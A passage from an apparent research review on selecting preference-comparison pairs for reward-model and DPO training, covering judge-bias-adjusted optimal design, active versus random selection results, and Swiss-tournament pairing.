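where A is the apparent information about quality, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. Suppose 100 comparisons each have p(1 − p) = 0.2, and the better answer is always one unit better and one unit longer. Then A, C and D are all 20, and nothing remains. The judge could be choosing quality or length, and no number of such comparisons can tell which. If the better answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, C is 0 and all 20 units remain.

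With more features, the same calculation uses matrices. The method, called nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), also gives more weight to errors that would change which answers a language model produces. Some human labels help separate the human reward from the judge's bias.

The researchers tested it on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena with 17 AI judges. The budgets ranged from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The main measure, regret, is the loss from following the estimated reward instead of a reference reward fitted to separate human data.

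| Selection rule | Regret, in thousandths | Accuracy on new human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Closest pairs | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Choosing the closest pairs was worse than collecting no new labels. The reward in this experiment had only two features, so the cause could be the same as in the earlier two-feature example, where evenly matched pairs gave little information about the overall scale of the weights. A judge's bias is also most likely to reverse the preference in a close pair.

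NAOD had 59% less regret than random selection, but it predicted human choices only 0.05 percentage points more accurately. The regret figures compare one two-feature reward with another, so they may exaggerate the practical benefit. NAOD also needs enough earlier data to learn the judge's bias. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels, it did worse than the same design without the bias adjustment when it had little earlier data, about as well when it had roughly 960 earlier observations, and better when it had twice as many.

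### When random pairs are enough

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection when a language model learned from its own answers through DPO. Their active rule first chose the prompts where the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. They tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, with several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges.

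With Qwen3-1.7B, active selection did no better than random selection under any of the three judges, and did worse under two. Each cycle of labelling and training also took about 20 times as long. The extra time matters less when people do the labelling, because their work is already slow and expensive, but even a short delay isn't worthwhile if the method doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

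Active selection did help when training was unstable. On the harmlessness task, training on random pairs sometimes made Gemma 2B much worse on general tests. Its score fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, and the drop varied greatly between runs. With active selection, the average change was less than half a point. Active selection protected the newer models much less.

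Both this rule and those in ActiveUltraFeedback select for large gaps, and both studies used DPO, but only ActiveUltraFeedback found a large advantage. The pools of answers may explain the difference. Oh and colleagues drew every answer from the model in training, so even the largest gap may be modest, while Melikidze and colleagues could pair a very large model's answer with a tiny model's. Oh and colleagues suggest that models in training already have most of the ability they need, so almost any varied set of their own answers is good enough. They tested only one active rule and trained no separate reward model, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from D-optimal selection.

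The best pairs can also depend on the model being trained. *ActiveDPO* (2025), whose method takes this into account, reports that of three preference datasets, the one that gave the best results for one version of Gemma 2B gave the worst for another. A tournament that ranks answers without reference to the model being trained can't adjust for this.

Some evidence favours difficult pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures a pair's difficulty by the reward gap that a DPO-trained model implies. Reward models trained on the selected pairs did better on RewardBench than those trained on pairs from an earlier margin-based method. However, the experiment used four existing datasets, so every pair already had a label. It shows which labelled pairs are worth training on, whereas an annotation team has to choose pairs before it sees any labels.

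### Reward models trained on tournament data

No published study seems to have compared a reward model trained on Swiss pairs with one trained on the same number of random pairs. Baidu used Swiss tournaments for its image model but did not make this comparison.

Swiss-style pairing has also helped train a coding agent without a reward model. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent attempt the same programming task several times, then had the same model compare the failed attempts on a Swiss-style schedule. They used a Bradley-Terry fit to turn the results into small extra rewards, so that failed attempts closer to a solution received more. After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% when it learned only from whether the code passed its tests. Random extra rewards of the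 same size did not produce this gain, so the comparisons contained useful information. However, the model saw a correct solution to each task when comparing attempts, which human annotators and AI judges often lack.

The closest case for text is *T-pro 2.0* (2025), which describes a Russian language model. The developers trained a 32-billion-parameter reward model on pairs from a tournament that grouped language models of similar quality. They reasoned that when a large model's answer is compared with a small model's, the winner is obvious and the reward model learns no subtle distinctions. This is the usual argument for Swiss pairing, but a Swiss tournament would match answers by their own results rather than by the quality of the models that wrote them.

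The developers trained the reward model on close pairs but then used it to find pairs with large gaps, by picking the best and worst of several answers to each instruction.
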